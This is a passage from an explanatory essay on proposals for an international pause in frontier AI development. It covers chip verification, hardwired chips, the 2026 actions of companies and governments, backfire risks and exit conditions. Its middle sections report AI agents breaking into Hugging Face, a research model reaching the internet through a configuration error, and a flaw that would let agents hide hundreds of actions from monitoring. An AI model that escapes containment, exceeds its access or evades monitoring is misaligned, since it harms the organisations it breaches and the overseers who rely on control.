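AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments need not wait for such devices. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside AI companies, with access to their buildings, messages and work records. Inspections could start much sooner, but they require more political will than attaching a box to a chip, because each country would get a close view of the other's most valuable secrets.

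Money is a smaller obstacle. The first verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

### Chips that only run approved models

The hardwired pause would reduce the need to watch what people do with their chips. A factory can build a model's structure and weights (the numbers that training produces) into a chip's circuits, so that nobody can load another model. Such chips already exist, but they sell poorly because better models soon make the built-in one outdated. A pause on new models would remove that drawback.

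A milder version would use a hardware lock. Aguirre's Keep The Future Human points out that most modern phones have hardware that accepts only approved operating systems, and AI chips could have something similar. A lock would cost less than a new kind of chip, but someone may break it.

Once hardwired chips had replaced the older ones, a country that wanted to resume training would first have to make new hardware, which would give its rivals time to respond. The pause would be weakest at the beginning, while the older chips were still in use. The Berkeley professors concede that it might not last without a thorough census of those chips. People could also use an approved model to look for better training methods, even if its weights were fixed in the circuits.

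### What better algorithms do to the limits

Limits on computing power weaken as training methods improve. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a factor of 3 a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the limit of 10²⁴ after about four years. At the fastest, a factor of 60, this would take about 13 months.

Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but they would soon be regulating ordinary computers. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. If the limit on unmonitored clusters fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to the capacity of one home computer in about three and a half to five years.

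The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training and chips. One precedent it cites is the 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as someone produced it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement complained that Plan A does nothing to stop the search for better methods, and wanted penalties for researchers who share their advances. Another replied that this was overstated, because Plan A is meant to slow such research.

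Secrecy also has drawbacks. One reply in that discussion argued that restricting what researchers say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another pointed out that if American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient method and could use it secretly.

It is unclear how fast methods would improve during a pause, because researchers develop many of them through large training runs. One reader estimated, without supporting evidence, that about 90 per cent of progress depends on scale. If a pause cut the yearly improvement, measured in doublings, by 90 per cent, the four years above would become about 42. Whether a pause enforced through chips could last for decades depends largely on the true share.

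### What companies have done

In June 2026, Anthropic warned in *When AI Builds Itself* that AI systems might soon design their own successors. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a Fudan University research centre in Shanghai, describes the report as a call for the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. It adds that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing is a fair reason to ask about Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is right.

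In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at its highest risk level, "critical", until it could build better controls, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the critical level. OpenAI shut down the research model involved, and in August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. On 1 September, it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level for cyberattacks, and two days later it began releasing the model with restrictions.

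Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

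This pause ended after a test, which is better than ending because time had passed. But outsiders had not confirmed the result. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. OpenAI also gave up little by pausing for eleven days, so the episode is weak evidence about what a company would do if a pause lasted a year and its rivals kept training.

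Amodei addressed that problem on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

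### What governments have done

"Super intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The term has the same meaning in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the United States and China announced in late September along with a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' announcements of the dialogue, which China's State Council calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

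On 10 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen nine days later and agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Bessent announced the agreement and said it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

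Other news from that week was worse for a pause. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Trump told the summit in Shenzhen the United States would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology. His government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before he met Xi. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes still open. The two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

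The warning channel resembles an early stage in MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, in which senior officials set up secure lines of communication. At that stage, each country would also tell the other about major training runs in advance, which neither has agreed to do.

### Ways a pause can backfire

Bostrom, whose model usually favours a short pause at most, lists several ways a pause could make things worse. Work might move underground or into military programmes, as Kurzweil also feared. Tracking chips is a reasonable way to detect a company working in secret, but armies have strong reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. The MIRI draft would also have American and Chinese intelligence services watch each other's programmes. The agreement in Shenzhen limits how armies use AI but not which systems they train.

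Unused computing power could also build up during a pause. If the stock of chips doubled every year for five years, developers would have 32 times as many when the pause ended. AI might then improve in one sudden jump, which would be more dangerous than steady progress because nobody would have time to find the problems. The hardwired pause deals with this best, since factories would stop making the chips that matter. The MIRI draft is one of the two proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that would cap production. Plan A lets computing power keep growing and raises the ceiling in steps. This works while the agreement lasts, but if the agreement collapsed, both sides would have far more chips to race with than when they signed it.

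Bostrom's list also includes an oppressive enforcement regime. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present race creates more. That comparison is hard to check. It is clearer that enforcement would become more intrusive over time, because regulators would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers or restrict more and more research. A ten-year pause could avoid most of this, but a fifty-year one probably couldn't, which supports Plan A's preference for a deadline.

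### Doubts about the danger and about rivals

Some critics think a pause would solve the wrong problem. According to Semafor, accelerationists dismissed Plan A because they don't believe that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did. They argue that confining AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and they would rather strengthen society's defences.

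The incidents of 2026 weaken part of this case. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so companies have already lost control of AI on a small scale. These incidents don't show that extinction is likely, and the worry about power remains. A pause on new models could protect the firms that already have the best ones. The Berkeley professors concede that those firms could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators prevent it.

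Plan A would make AI companies publish everything except their models' weights, Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look*. The models would be available to people everywhere. This would reduce the leading companies' advantage but also give two governments more control over AI than any company has now.

The most common objection is that rivals won't comply. Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, takes Anthropic's warning seriously but calls a global pause "structurally unlikely". Supporters reply that inspections make trust unnecessary. They also argue that China would benefit from an enforced tie because it is behind. That is a good reason for China to sign, but the United States could refuse on the same grounds. Bessent said that American laboratories need to keep their lead.

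The control over chips that supporters rely on may not last either. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that export controls have had limited effect, since Chinese firms built very capable models anyway, and that they help Chinese chips replace American ones. Bessent said that China was ordering few American chips while it tried to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeded, a pause would depend on inspecting factories that only the Chinese government controls. Export controls meant to win the race could therefore make a pause harder to agree on.

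A country could also start a pause alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a temporary American pause during which companies might have to use all their computing power to serve customers. This is simple to enforce, and the paper proposes it only as a stopgap. If Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the pause could not be much more than a stopgap.

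### Whether the exit conditions could be met

The 2025 statement requires broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" before a ban is lifted. Researchers would have to agree about a system that nobody has built, and forecasting groups' estimates of the risk now differ more than tenfold. The statement also names nobody to decide when researchers have agreed. A government that copied this wording into law would probably create a ban that nobody could end, even if the technical problem had been solved.

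The MIRI draft has a procedure for ending the halt but doesn't specify what researchers would have to demonstrate first. A conference would review the treaty every three years, and the council could change it by unanimous vote, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in force by voting no. A member could also withdraw with twelve months' notice, during which the others could take steps to ensure that it kept no capacity to build superintelligence. Withdrawal is the easiest way out and the most dangerous, because it requires no evidence of safety.

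Plan A comes closest to having conditions that someone could meet, because it divides the decision into steps. For AI systems no more capable than the best humans, its case for safety rests mainly on keeping them inside secure data centres. Teams can test that by trying to break out, as OpenAI's agents did in September. The last step is to give AI systems final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons, and people must first be very certain that the systems share human aims. No test for this exists, and the systems under examination would have done much of the research. Alexander would let the work take until 2100 if necessary, but he also expects an agreement that did nothing for fifty years to collapse.

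The hardwired pause has no exit condition. The proposal gives its likely duration as a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The pause could therefore end because it had stopped working, before anyone had learned to make superintelligence safe. A government that adopted it would have to add an exit condition, and Plan A's tests of containment would be a reasonable start.

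*Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools to verify a slowdown, and outsiders can check whether such tools work. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification. The dialogue between the United States and China would be an obvious place to start, but the aims Bessent described before the Shenzhen meeting were testing models, keeping humans in command and reporting incidents, with no mention of verifying a slowdown.
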